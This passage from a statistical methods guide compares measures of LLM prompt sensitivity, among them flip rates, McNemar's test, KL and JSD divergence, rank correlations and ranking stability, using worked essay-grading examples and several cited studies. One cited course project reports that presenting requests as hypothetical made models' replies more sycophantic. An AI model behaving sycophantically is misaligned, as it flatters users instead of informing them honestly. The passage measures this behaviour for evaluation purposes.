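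Results close to this extreme are very unstable. If exactly one of 100 essays fails under each prompt, phi is 1 when it's the same essay and −0.01 when it's a different one, even though the two prompts still agree on 98 essays. Mutual information falls from 0.08 bits to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of such measures with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the items with replacement and recalculates the measure each time. When the same single essay fails under both prompts, about 37% of those samples will not contain it, which leaves phi undefined.

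A researcher who reports phi or mutual information should therefore also report the four counts. The flip rate doesn't have this problem with lopsided answers. But all three measures have a larger weakness, because they ignore changes in probability that don't change the answer. Yang and colleagues found all three far less powerful than measures that use the probabilities directly.

### McNemar's test

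McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, shows whether flips lean in one direction. It leaves out every item with the same verdict in both conditions. If the treatment doesn't favour either verdict, each remaining item is equally likely to have flipped one way or the other, like a coin toss. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the exact two-sided P value is

P = min{1, 2 × Pr[Binomial(b + c, ½) ≤ min(b, c)]}.

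Yang and Wang used this test to compare prompts on the same beams and disks. One treatment was a scoring rule, which promised 1 point for a correct answer, took away 9 for a wrong one and gave 0 for "cannot solve". It also told the model to answer only if it was more than 90% confident. Another treatment let the model run Python code. These are six of their comparisons on impossible designs, including one repeat run:

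| Model and items | Treatment | Designs rejected | Flips to rejection | Flips to acceptance | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, disks | Scoring rule | 5 → 18 of 18 | 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Opus 5, beams | Scoring rule | 1 → 7 of 20 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Opus 5.5, beams | Scoring rule | 20 → 19 of 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6-Luna, disks | Scoring rule | 10 → 11 of 18 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Opus 5, disks | Python | 9 → 10 of 18 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
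| Opus 5, disks | None (repeat run) | 9 → 8 of 18 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

A flip rate needs to be compared with the flip rate of a repeat run. In the disk comparisons, Opus 5's answers flipped on 7 of 18 designs (39%) when it had access to Python, but the repeat run also had 7 flips. Yang and colleagues found something similar with rewording. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence.

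A P value of 1 doesn't show that a treatment had no effect. GPT-6-Luna changed its verdict on 11 of 18 disks, but the changes went in both directions, so McNemar's test can't show whether the treatment caused them or they were ordinary variation between runs.

The test also needs at least six flips to reach significance at the 5% level, even if they all go in the same direction. Five flips in the same direction give P = 0.0625, which is the result Yang and Wang got when they clarified the beam problems for Opus 5, and six give P = 0.03. Of the study's 40 comparisons of treatments with the ordinary prompt, 27 had fewer than six flips, and 15 of those had none.

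Correcting for the number of tests makes statistical significance even harder to reach. The scoring rule raised Opus 5's rejections of impossible disks from 9 of 18 to 18 of 18, with no flips the other way and an uncorrected P value of 0.004. Holm's correction for multiple tests raised the P value to 0.14.

An improvement is impossible to detect when a model already has a perfect score. Opus 5.5 rejected all 20 impossible beams under the ordinary prompt, so the scoring rule could not increase that number. A reduction would be hard to detect too. If the rule made the model accept 10% of the beams it had always rejected, only about 1% of experiments with 20 beams would produce the six flips needed to detect the change. If it made the model accept 30%, 58% of experiments would. Rejections actually fell from 20 to 19, and the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 24 percentage points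 to a rise of 12. Yang and Wang acknowledge the same limitation in a later comparison of two answer formats, which produced 79 and 80 rejections out of 80.

The opposite end of the scale has the same problem. The scoring rule was meant to make most models reject more designs without rejecting solvable ones. Opus 5 rejected 0 of 20 solvable beams both with and without the rule, which is encouraging, but the interval for the difference still extends 16 percentage points in each direction.

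Pairing also works only if the two conditions run under the same circumstances. With the same ordinary prompt, Opus 5 rejected 9 of the 18 impossible disks in one round of tests and 13 in another nine days later. Yang and Wang can't rule out that the provider changed the model between rounds. If they had compared a new prompt with the older control run, they might have wrongly attributed four extra rejections to the new prompt. They based their conclusions about answer formats on conditions they started together.

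### When only the decision matters

Despite these weaknesses, exact match on the verdict is often the right measure. Engineering software that passes on a model's numbers whenever the verdict is "solved" will do so even if the model also wrote that the beam would collapse. A researcher who wants to know whether a new prompt makes this software safer should count how many verdicts change, and in which direction.

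Exact match also needs no access to token probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide, and no person or model to judge the replies. Anyone with the stored outputs can repeat the calculation and get the same number. Checking for a canary string, a fixed phrase that researchers use in tests of prompt injection, has the same advantages.

Classifying the text of a reply takes much more work. Yang and Wang wrote rules to identify accepted replies in which the model had acknowledged that the design was impossible, and had a second model classify a sample independently. The two methods agreed on 83 of 94 replies. Of the 38 replies that the rules classified as acknowledging the problem, the second model agreed on 32 (84%), just below the 85% standard the researchers had set in advance.

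However, the verdict has to come from the task that people will actually give the model. Opus 5 rejected all of a new set of 40 impossible designs when asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. When the prompt asked for a full solution with a single status, it accepted 21 of the same 40. A researcher who tested a new prompt only on the short question would start from a perfect score and could miss a large improvement in the full solutions.

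## Measuring the size and direction of a change

A flip rate measures how many answers a treatment changed, but not how much each one changed. A researcher can also measure the size and direction of each change if the outputs are numbers or if the probability of each answer is available.

### Signed and absolute change

The signed change for an item is its treated score minus its control score. The absolute change is the size of that difference without its sign. For n items with signed changes d₁ to dₙ, the averages are

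mean signed change = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

mean absolute change = (1/n) Σ |dᵢ|.

A comparison of each condition with the first run of the eight essays gives these values, in marks:

| Condition | Mean signed change | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | 0 | 1 |
| "Raised" | +3 | 3 |
| "Reordered" | 0 | 7.75 |

The "reordered" condition changed the marks most, but its mean signed change is the same as the repeat run's because its gains and losses cancel. For example, essay G gained 12 marks and essay H lost 12. The mean absolute change avoids this cancellation but ignores direction, so the plea would still score 3 if every increase had been a decrease of the same size.

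A mean signed change of zero is weak evidence of no average effect when the individual changes vary a lot. In the "raised" condition, the changes have a standard deviation of 1.3 marks, so the 95% interval for the average effect runs from +1.9 to +4.1. In the "reordered" condition, the standard deviation is 8.7 and the interval runs from −7.3 to +7.3. The new framing could easily raise or lower marks by several points on average, and eight essays are too few to rule out either.

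Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, used both measures. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, with five runs per language. They then repeated everything with a slightly different prompt, in which "You are now completing" became "Please complete the following", for example. The questionnaires use different scales, so the researchers divided each change by the range of its scale:

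Δ = (score under prompt B − score under prompt A) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

A change of half a point is 0.125 of the range on a scale from 1 to 5 but 0.05 of the range on a scale from 0 to 10. The average of |Δ|, which ignores the direction of each change, shows how much the answers depend on the prompt. To find out whether prompt B pushed answers in a consistent direction, the researchers kept the signs and used a t-test to compare the average Δ with zero, separately for each of 20 traits. They analyzed changes in the share of unanswered questions in the same two ways.

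By the absolute measure, the two GPT-5.4 models' answers changed relatively little. Across models, the prompt changed answers to the moral foundations questionnaire the most, and answers to the questionnaires on social dominance and sadistic impulses comparatively little. Most models scored very low on these last two, so their answers may have been stable only because they were near the bottom of the scale.

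The cause of the changes is also uncertain, because Shao and colleagues ran prompt A in April 2026 and prompt B in June, and they acknowledge that the models may have changed in between. Their t-tests use up to 90 pairs of scores per trait, but five runs of one model in one language tend to give similar answers. Treating those runs as independent probably makes the evidence for a consistent direction look stronger than it is.

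### Absolute change when nothing has changed

Random variation tends to cancel in a signed average, but it always adds to an absolute one. Suppose that each mark contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Two runs of the same prompt then differ by an average of

2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ.

If marks have a standard deviation of 5, the mean absolute change is 5.6 marks even when the prompt stays the same. A researcher who reported that a new prompt "changed marks by 5.6 points on average" would be describing random variation.

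The noise also makes real effects hard to detect. If a treatment raises every mark by exactly 3, the mean signed change rises from 0 to 3, but the mean absolute change rises only from 5.6 to 6.1, because many essays lose at least as much from the noise as they gain from the treatment. For 80% power, a test of the signed change needs about 45 essays, while a test of whether the absolute change is larger than in a repeat run needs roughly a thousand.

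Absolute change is only useful when compared with the absolute change between repeat runs of the same prompt, because noise alone produces a change of 5.6 marks. Averaging four runs of each prompt reduces this to 2.8 marks.

### Changes in probability

When a model chooses between "yes" and "no", the natural score is the probability of "yes". In the example from Yang and colleagues, this probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85, so the signed change is −0.10. But researchers often use other measures that treat changes near 0 and 1 differently.

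The log-odds of "yes" is

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

At a probability of 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1 and the log-odds is 2.94. At 0.85, the odds are about 5.7 to 1 and the log-odds is 1.73, a change of −1.21. Log-odds has no upper or lower limit, so it can still change by a large amount when a model is almost certain.

Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) compares two whole distributions. If P(k) is the probability of answer k under the control prompt and Q(k) its probability under the treatment, then

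KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/Q(k)), summed over all the possible answers.

It is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the shift from 0.95 to 0.85,

KL = 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.15) = 0.152 − 0.079 = 0.073 bits.

KL depends on which distribution comes first. With the control and the treatment swapped, the result is 0.101 bits. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes this difference by comparing both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

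JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

In the example, M gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, and JSD is 0.021 bits. JSD can't exceed 1 bit, which it reaches only when the two distributions have no answers in common. Both KL and JSD work for any number of answers, but neither shows direction. For example, JSD is the same whether the probability of "yes" rises from 0.85 to 0.95 or falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

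These measures can disagree about which of two changes is larger:

| Probability of "yes" | Change in probability | Change in log-odds | KL (bits) | JSD (bits) | Most likely answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | −0.10 | −1.21 | 0.073 | 0.021 | No |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.029 | 0.007 | Yes |
| 0.9999 → 0.999 | −0.0009 | −2.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | No |

The last change is the smallest by probability, KL and JSD but the largest by log-odds. The right measure depends on the use. For a multiple-choice exam, a change of 0.0009 is negligible. If "no" stands for a dangerous action that an agent has a million chances to take, the same change increases the expected number of dangerous actions from 100 to 1,000, and only the log-odds shows a large change.

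### How much the probabilities add

Yang and colleagues used a simulation to compare the power of these measures with that of flip rate, phi and mutual information. They started from the real log-odds that two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, gave for 100 medical cases. Each model answered three yes-or-no questions about every case, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. They then made two altered versions of the log-odds for each answer. The baseline version added random noise, to represent harmless rewording. The treated version added the same kind of noise plus an extra random shift, to represent the treatment's effect. A good test should detect that the treated version had moved further from the original than the baseline version had.

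The researchers calculated KL and JSD from the probabilities. For the other three measures, they drew one "yes" or "no" from each probability, as if they could see only the model's answer. They repeated this 1,000 times for each effect size.

For moderate effects on the 8-billion-parameter model's answers about clinic visits, KL and JSD detected the treatment almost every time. Flip rate, phi and mutual information detected it only about 5% of the time, the rate expected from false alarms alone. On a question the model had answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, phi and mutual information never detected an effect of any size. All the measures needed larger effects with the bigger model, whose answers were more confident. When the researchers set the treatment effect to zero, the tests raised a false alarm 4.3% of the time on average, and no test exceeded 7.5%, so extra false alarms don't explain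 the higher power of KL and JSD.

This is strong evidence for recording probabilities when they are available, but the simulation favours KL and JSD because its treatment had no overall direction. The treatment raised the log-odds for some cases and lowered them for others at random, so a mean signed change would usually miss it. Many real treatments, such as a plea for generosity, should push most items the same way, and the simulation doesn't show how KL and JSD compare with signed measures for those treatments.

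### Regression on a signed treatment

Some treatments can be applied in two opposite directions. Yang and colleagues tested this on biographies of professors and nurses, using equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They asked two Qwen3 models for each person's profession and recorded the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse". They then swapped the gendered words, so that "he" became "she" and vice versa.

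The researchers predicted that making a biography female would lower the log-odds of "professor" and that making it male would raise it. In an ordinary mean signed change, these two effects would cancel. The researchers therefore gave each biography a number dᵢ, which was +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and fitted

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ.

Here Δᵢ is the log-odds for the swapped biography minus the log-odds for a paraphrase of the original, and εᵢ is whatever the swap doesn't explain. Because dᵢ is always +1 or −1, the estimate of β is just an average in which the changes for biographies made male have their signs reversed:

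β = (1/N) Σ dᵢΔᵢ.

Swapping the gender in 4,472 biographies flipped only 0.7 percentage points more of Qwen3-32B's answers than paraphrasing did, and the average JSD was 0.005 higher. But making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit (β = −0.485). A second version of the regression, which used the log-odds as the outcome and added the model's response to the original biography as a predictor, gave almost the same estimate.

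The smaller Qwen3-8B was tested on less data, a separate set of 1,724 biographies. Its extra flip rate was 0.3 points and no longer significant (p = 0.09), but JSD still detected the difference (p = 0.00002), and β was −0.55.

The practical effect of a shift of half a log-odds unit depends on how certain the model already was. The shift multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.62. If the model had been undecided, the probability would fall from 50% to 38%. But the log-odds in this experiment had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so the models were nearly certain about most people. At a log-odds of 15, the same shift raises the probability of "nurse" from about 3 in 10 million to 5 in 10 million. The regression is good evidence that the model links gender with profession, but the flip rate better measures how often this link changed the answer for these biographies. On a set of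 more ambiguous biographies, the same β would cause many more flips.

Researchers also have to choose the coding before they see the results. In the "reordered" condition, essays A, C, E and G gained marks and the other four lost them. If a researcher had predicted this pattern, perhaps because the new framing favoured creative essays and A, C, E and G were the creative ones, β would be 7.75 marks and would support the prediction. A researcher who instead chose the signs after seeing the marks would get 7.75 whatever the essays were like, because β would then equal the mean absolute change. Choosing the signs this way for the repeat run would give an "effect" of 1 mark.

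### Outliers

A single extreme value can dominate an average. Suppose the grading model's reply for essay H in the "raised" condition lost its last digit, so 91 became 9. The other seven essays still gained between 2 and 5 marks each, but the mean signed change drops from +3 to −7.25. The 95% interval runs from about −32 to +18, so the effect is no longer detectable. The median change is still +3. Rank-based tests also limit the influence of an extreme value, because they use the rank of each change instead of its size.

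One extreme item can dominate the average KL more easily than the average JSD, because KL has no upper limit. If the probability of "yes" falls from almost 1 to one in a million, KL is about 20 bits. If 99 of 100 items shift from 0.95 to 0.85 and the last one makes this extreme drop, the average KL is 0.27 bits, and nearly three quarters of it comes from that one item. The average JSD is 0.031 bits, and about a third of it comes from that item.

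Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested a change that had to affect the output. They swapped the gender in patient descriptions and asked Llama 3.1 70B whether the patient was male. Compared with paraphrasing, the swap increased the average KL by 19.55 and the average JSD by 0.948, which is close to the maximum possible JSD.

KL is infinite if an answer is possible under the control prompt but has zero probability under the treatment. A model's own probabilities are almost never exactly zero, but estimates from a few sampled answers often are. If ten control runs include one "no" and ten treated runs include none, the estimated KL from control to treatment is infinite, while the estimated JSD is finite.

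### Coarse scales and thresholds

A pass mark of 60 hides the effect in the "raised" condition, and a scale with a few more steps can hide it too. Suppose the grader gave one of five grades, each covering 20 marks, instead of a mark out of 100. Only essay G would move up a grade, from the 60–79 band to the 80–100 band. In this example, the average rise would be an eighth of a grade, or 2.5 marks, which is close to the true value of 3. But a paired t-test on seven zeros and a single change gives p = 0.35, compared with less than 0.001 for the marks, so the grades provide much weaker evidence of an effect.

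A five-day project by participants in a 2026 AI safety course used both yes-or-no and continuous scales. The participants rewrote the prompts of three tests in 26 ways, ranging from typos and formatting to changes of tone, and ran them on 14 models. Another model judged the replies. It answered yes or no to whether each reply was honest in the first test and whether it tried to persuade in the second. In the third, it scored sycophancy from 0 to 1.

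The signed changes were mostly inconsistent across tests and models, but presenting a request as hypothetical did make replies more sycophantic, especially in less capable models. The participants learned more from the absolute changes. On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed nearly every model's scores more than repeating the original did. This pattern was less clear on the two yes-or-no tests.

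The difference in scale may be part of the reason. The project ran each reworded prompt only four times, so the average of a yes-or-no outcome had to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 25 percentage points. But the tests also measured different behaviours, used only two or three original prompts each, and produced many scores close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction. A fair comparison would score the same replies on both scales.

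The project also varied the "dosage" of some changes, for example by using slight and strong versions of the same tone. This is a useful addition to any of the measures above. A researcher can number the versions 0, 1, 2 and 3 and use regression to estimate how much the score changes with each step. A steady increase is harder to explain by an accident of wording than a single difference between two prompts. It isn't conclusive, because stronger versions may also be longer, and the model could be responding to length. The participants expected deeper changes, such as a new tone, to matter more than typos and formatting, but found no clear trend.

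Researchers can also lose information by counting only changes above a fixed size. Ren and colleagues' cut-off of 0.15 would ignore the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 even if it occurred on every item. Similarly, counting only changes of more than 5 marks would miss every change in the "raised" condition, although the average effect is clearly above zero.

When scores are noisy, the same threshold also counts changes that the treatment didn't cause. If an essay's score has a standard deviation of 5 marks across runs, 48% of essays change by more than 5 marks between two runs of the same prompt. A treatment that adds 3 marks to every essay raises this share only to 52%. It is better to estimate the average change with an interval and compare the whole interval with the smallest change that would matter. The researcher should choose that smallest change in advance, on practical grounds such as how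 many marks separate two grades.

### Measuring changes in how words combine

The interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS) of Qin and colleagues looks for changes that need not appear in the answer at all. It starts from the log-odds of the correct answer, which the researchers calculate again and again with different words hidden from the model. This shows how much each combination of words contributes beyond its parts. In "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, the contribution of the two words together is

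I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither),

where v is the log-odds when the model can see only the words named, out of these two. Larger combinations follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting. The full method also measures a second kind of contribution, which appears when any one of several words is visible.

The researchers do this for the same question under two prompts that differ only in formatting, such as "Answers:" and "ANSWERS:". They rescale the contributions so that the strongest has size 1, and keep those above 0.1 under at least one prompt. If a combination contributes I under one prompt and J under the other, its instability is

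|I − J| / ((|I| + |J|)/2).

IPS is the average of this value over combinations, pairs of prompts, and questions. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 2. In one of the study's examples, the question is which of four animals does not lay eggs. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.624 to 0.608, so the formula gives 0.03. The contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, so the formula gives 2.

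Among 50 open models, IPS ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced it considerably. To validate the metric, Qin and colleagues compared it with output consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer under different prompts. Models with a higher IPS tended to be less consistent. Changing the 0.1 cut-off to other values between 0.05 and 0.20 hardly affected the ranking of models, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 between rankings.

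The correlation with output consistency is reassuring, but it doesn't support the most interesting claim for IPS, that it detects instability the answers don't show. To test that claim, researchers would need to check whether a high IPS on a question with a stable answer predicts that the answer will flip under some later prompt. The formula also gives the maximum of 2 to every contribution that changes sign, even if it only goes from 0.11 to −0.01, so a model with many weak contributions could look very unstable although little of importance has changed.

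IPS also requires a lot of computation. A 10-word question has 1,024 combinations of visible and hidden words, and the researchers have to run the model on all of them for each prompt. Ignoring uninformative words or merging related ones reduces the number of combinations.

### Models that don't reveal their probabilities

KL, JSD, log-odds and IPS all need the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. Yang and colleagues point out that closed models such as Claude don't provide them, and that the probability of the next token means little when the answer is a long text. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final "yes" depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so it isn't the overall probability of "yes" for that prompt. The researchers switched reasoning mode off in the biographies experiment.

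A researcher can also estimate an answer's probability by running each prompt many times and counting how often the answer appears. This works for any model, but detecting a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 on a single question with 80% power takes about 140 runs of each prompt. With direct access to the model's probabilities, one run of each would be enough.

Small samples can also make identical distributions appear to diverge. If a model says "yes" exactly half the time under both prompts, ten answers from each will have an average JSD of about 0.04 bits. That is nearly twice the JSD of the real change from 0.95 to 0.85. A researcher who estimates JSD from sampled answers therefore also needs to calculate it between two sets of control runs of the same size.

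## Rank-based measures

Researchers often use ranks when scores contain outliers, or when equal steps on a scale may not mean equal differences. They can do this in four ways. They can rank the items under each prompt and compare the two orders. To see whether scores rose, they can rank the changes, or rank all the scores together. Studies of several models often rank the models under each prompt to see whether the wording affects which one looks best. Within a single model, researchers can look up an answer's position in the list of likely next tokens. The same prompt change can have a large effect by one of these measures and none by another.

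### The order of the items

Spearman's rho compares each item's rank under the control prompt, rᵢ, with its rank under the treatment, sᵢ. If no items are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(rᵢ − sᵢ)² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, where tied items share the average of their ranks. It is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if the treatment reverses the order, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

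In the "reordered" condition, the new framing swaps essay A with B, C with D, E with F, and G with H. Each essay moves one place, so the squared differences add up to 8, and ρ is 1 − 48/504, or 0.905.

Kendall's tau uses pairs of items. A pair is concordant if the same item scores higher under both prompts and discordant if the treatment reverses the pair. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no ties,

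τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Eight essays form 28 pairs. The new framing reverses the order of 4 of them, so τ is (24 − 4)/28, or 0.714. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, here 14%, which makes τ easier to interpret than ρ. The two coefficients are on different scales, so a τ of 0.71 in one study doesn't indicate a larger change than a ρ of 0.90 in another.

A version called τ_b allows for ties. If T₁ pairs are tied only under the control and T₂ only under the treatment,

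τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)).

In the "raised" condition, the essays stay in the same order, so ρ and τ are both 1, as they are for the repeat run. A rank correlation therefore does not detect the rise in marks.

### Whether the treated scores are higher

Wilcoxon's signed-rank test starts from the signed change for each item. The researcher drops any changes of zero, ranks the rest by size without regard to sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive changes:

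W⁺ = Σ rank(|dᵢ|), summed over items with dᵢ > 0.

If the treatment has no effect, each change is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2ⁿ patterns of signs are equally likely. In the "raised" condition, all eight changes are positive and W⁺ is 36, the maximum. Only two of the 256 patterns are this extreme, all positive and all negative, so p = 2/256, or 0.008. In the "reordered" condition, the positive and negative changes each have a rank sum of 18, so p = 1.

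An outlier can still affect the test when there are few items. If essay H's mark loses its last digit, as in the earlier example, its change of −81 gets only rank 8, but with eight essays that raises p from 0.008 to 0.16.

The Mann-Whitney test is for unpaired scores, for example when different essays go to each prompt. It compares every treated score with every control score. The statistic U is the number of comparisons in which the treated score is higher, plus half the number of ties. Dividing U by the total number of comparisons gives the probability of superiority, the chance that a randomly chosen treated score is higher than a randomly chosen control score:

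PS = U / (n_treated × n_control) = P(treated > control) + ½ P(tie).

A value of 0.5 means that neither condition tends to score higher. For the "raised" condition, the treated mark is higher in 36 of the 64 comparisons, so PS is 0.56, even though all eight essays' marks rose. The test gives p ≈ 0.7. Most of the 64 comparisons involve two different essays, and marks differ between essays by far more than the average 3 marks added by the plea for generosity. For example, essay A rises from 35 to 38, but 38 is lower than every other essay's control mark. If marks are roughly normal and have the same spread as in the first run, a Mann-Whitney test needs about 650 essays under each prompt to detect a 3-mark rise with 80% power.

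These are the results for all three conditions, each compared with the first run:

| Condition | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Signed-rank p | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Raised" | 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.56 |
| "Reordered" | 0.905 | 0.714 | 1 | 0.50 |

Only the signed-rank test clearly distinguishes "raised" from the repeat run, and only the correlations distinguish "reordered" from it. The "reordered" marks are the same eight numbers as in the first run, given to different essays, so no test that ignores the pairing can detect a difference. Which rank-based measure to use therefore depends on whether the researcher is asking about the order of the items or the level of the scores and, for the level, on whether the scores are paired.

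Ignoring a grouping can also hide changes in real data. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) had ten models describe alien creatures. Three other models scored each description from 0 to 10 by judging how many of ten features, such as movement and body symmetry, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. The researchers pooled the ten models' descriptions, 300 per prompt, and used Mann-Whitney tests to compare five other prompts with a plain one. Their effect size was the rank-biserial correlation, 2 × PS − 1. Asking for a creature as different from Earth life as possible gave 0.97, so a description written under that prompt would score higher than one from the plain prompt in about 98% of comparisons. Placing the creature on a planet without light gave 0.01, with p = 1 after correction for multiple tests. But under the no-light prompt, Llama 4 Maverick's average rose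 from 3.99 to 5.31, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 3.20 to 2.37. Pooling the models hid both changes, though each is more than three standard errors.

### Probability of superiority and AUC

The probability of superiority is also called the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Researchers use it to score detectors, including those for injected prompts. Suppose someone sees only a mark, and guesses that the grading prompt contained the plea for generosity if the mark is above some threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of treated marks above the threshold against the share of control marks above it, as the threshold moves from the highest mark to the lowest.

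The curve goes up by 1/n_treated each time the threshold passes a treated mark and moves right by 1/n_control each time it passes a control mark. Each move to the right adds a strip of area under the curve, and the strip's height is the share of treated marks that are higher than that control mark. The total area is therefore the average of that share over all the control marks, which is the probability of superiority. When a treated mark equals a control mark, the curve moves diagonally, and the pair adds half the area it would add if the treated mark were higher. This matches the half point for ties.

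An AUC can describe the overlap between any two sets of scores, even if nobody intends to build a detector. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) used one to test whether a common measure of text similarity distinguishes pairs of answers that express the same idea from pairs that don't. The median AUC over 15 prompts was 0.727, so a pair with the same idea had a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time.

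### Rankings of models

Benchmarks usually compare models on a single prompt. If another wording changed every model's score by the same amount, the comparison would still hold. Researchers therefore often check whether the models' ranking stays the same when the prompt changes. This check ranks whole models, so a stable ranking is little evidence that the prompt left any model's answers unchanged.

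*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models that check whether a paper's references are genuine. Four models were given the same 150 references under four prompts: the standard one, one without the list of error types, one that encouraged the answer "uncertain", and a shortened one. Across the three alternative prompts, 17.4% of verdicts differed from those under the standard prompt. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 58.0% of genuine references under the standard prompt but 21.2% under the shortened one. Yet the rankings of the four models under different prompts had an average Spearman correlation of 0.90, and the study describes the ranking as prompt-invariant.

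This is weaker evidence than it seems because it ranks only four models. Swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers ρ to 0.8, and the next lowest possible value is 0.6. The average of 0.90 comes from six comparisons between prompts, three with identical orders and three with one swap. A random order would give a ρ of 0.8 or more 17% of the time (4 of the 24 possible orders).

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger attribute the only departure from perfect agreement in the F1 rankings to a near tie between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose scores differed by 0.001. F1 combines the share of fabricated references that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The share of fabricated references caught shows another swap. GPT-5.1 led Sonnet 4.6 by 5.8 points without the list of error types and trailed it by 3.9 points with the shortened prompt. The sample had only 81 fabricated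 references, so these gaps could be due to chance. The researchers rely on their single prompt to compare models, but more cautiously treat the rate of false alarms as specific to the wording. A conference would need that rate to know how many honest authors it would accuse.

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen used more models and got less stable rankings. They rewrote their plain prompt in five ways and collected 10 descriptions per model for each version. The table compares each rewording with the plain prompt. Its last three columns are calculated from the models' published averages, and the signed-rank test treats each model as one item.

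| Rewording | Spearman's ρ | Mean absolute change | Models that rose | Signed-rank p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Picture an organism…" | 0.88 | 2.38 | 10 of 10 | 0.002 |
| B: "Describe, in detail, a creature…" | 0.97 | 0.49 | 5 of 10 | 0.49 |
| C: "Imagine a living being that evolved…" | 0.87 | 1.40 | 10 of 10 | 0.002 |
| D: "Think of a creature…" | 0.81 | 0.95 | 5 of 10 | 0.43 |
| E: "Envision a creature…" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 10 | 0.38 |

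Rewording A had much the same effect as the "raised" condition. It added 1.0 to 3.7 points to every model's score but left the ranking largely intact. Rewording E changed the scores much less, raising some and lowering others, but it changed the ranking more. Qwen3.8 27B fell from fourth to ninth, and GPT-6 Astra rose from ninth to fifth. A researcher who looked only at ρ would conclude that E was the more disruptive prompt, even though A changed the scores more.

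The study set a standard in advance for calling two wordings equivalent: ρ of at least 0.9 and an average difference of no more than 1 point. Only one of the 15 possible pairs of wordings met it. But even an unchanged prompt might not have met the standard for ρ. The plain prompt's averages have a variance of 1.75 between models, while descriptions by the same model have a variance of about 3.1. Averaging 30 descriptions, as the researchers did for the plain prompt, reduces that noise to about 0.10, so real differences between models account for about 1.65. With 10 descriptions the noise is about 0.31. A repeat of the plain prompt with 10 descriptions per model would therefore correlate with the original at about

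1.65 / √(1.75 × 1.96) = 0.89,

and two such repeats would correlate at about 0.84. These are ordinary correlations, but rank correlations should be similar. The researchers acknowledge that noise may have contributed to the low number of passes.

They also compared each ρ with the values they got after randomly shuffling the models' names, and 23 of the 30 ρ values exceeded the range expected by chance. Most pairs of rankings are therefore related, but this test can't show whether the wording changed the ranking. That requires comparing each ρ with the correlation between two runs of the same prompt.

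### Which part of the ranking changes

A single coefficient doesn't show where in a ranking the changes occur. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports three further measures. The reversal rate is the share of pairs of models that change order, excluding pairs tied under either prompt. Top-three overlap is the number of models in the top three under both prompts, divided by the number in the top three under at least one. The overlap is 1/5 (0.20) if the two lists share one model and 2/4 (0.50) if they share two. The largest rank displacement is the most places any model moves.

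Their tasks asked for a short answer with an exact number of words, which a program can count. The control wording was "Answer using exactly N words", and 11 models complied with it 49.2% of the time on average. Five other wordings of the same requirement gave these results:

| Wording | Compliance | τ_b | Reversed pairs | Top-three overlap | Largest displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 27.9% | 0.624 | 18.5% | 1.00 | 5 |
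| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" | 34.0% | 0.844 | 7.4% | 0.50 | 2 |
| "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N" | 25.2% | 0.673 | 16.4% | 0.50 | 4 |
| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% | 0.514 | 24.1% | 0.20 | 4 |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | 36.9% | 0.745 | 12.7% | 0.50 | 3 |

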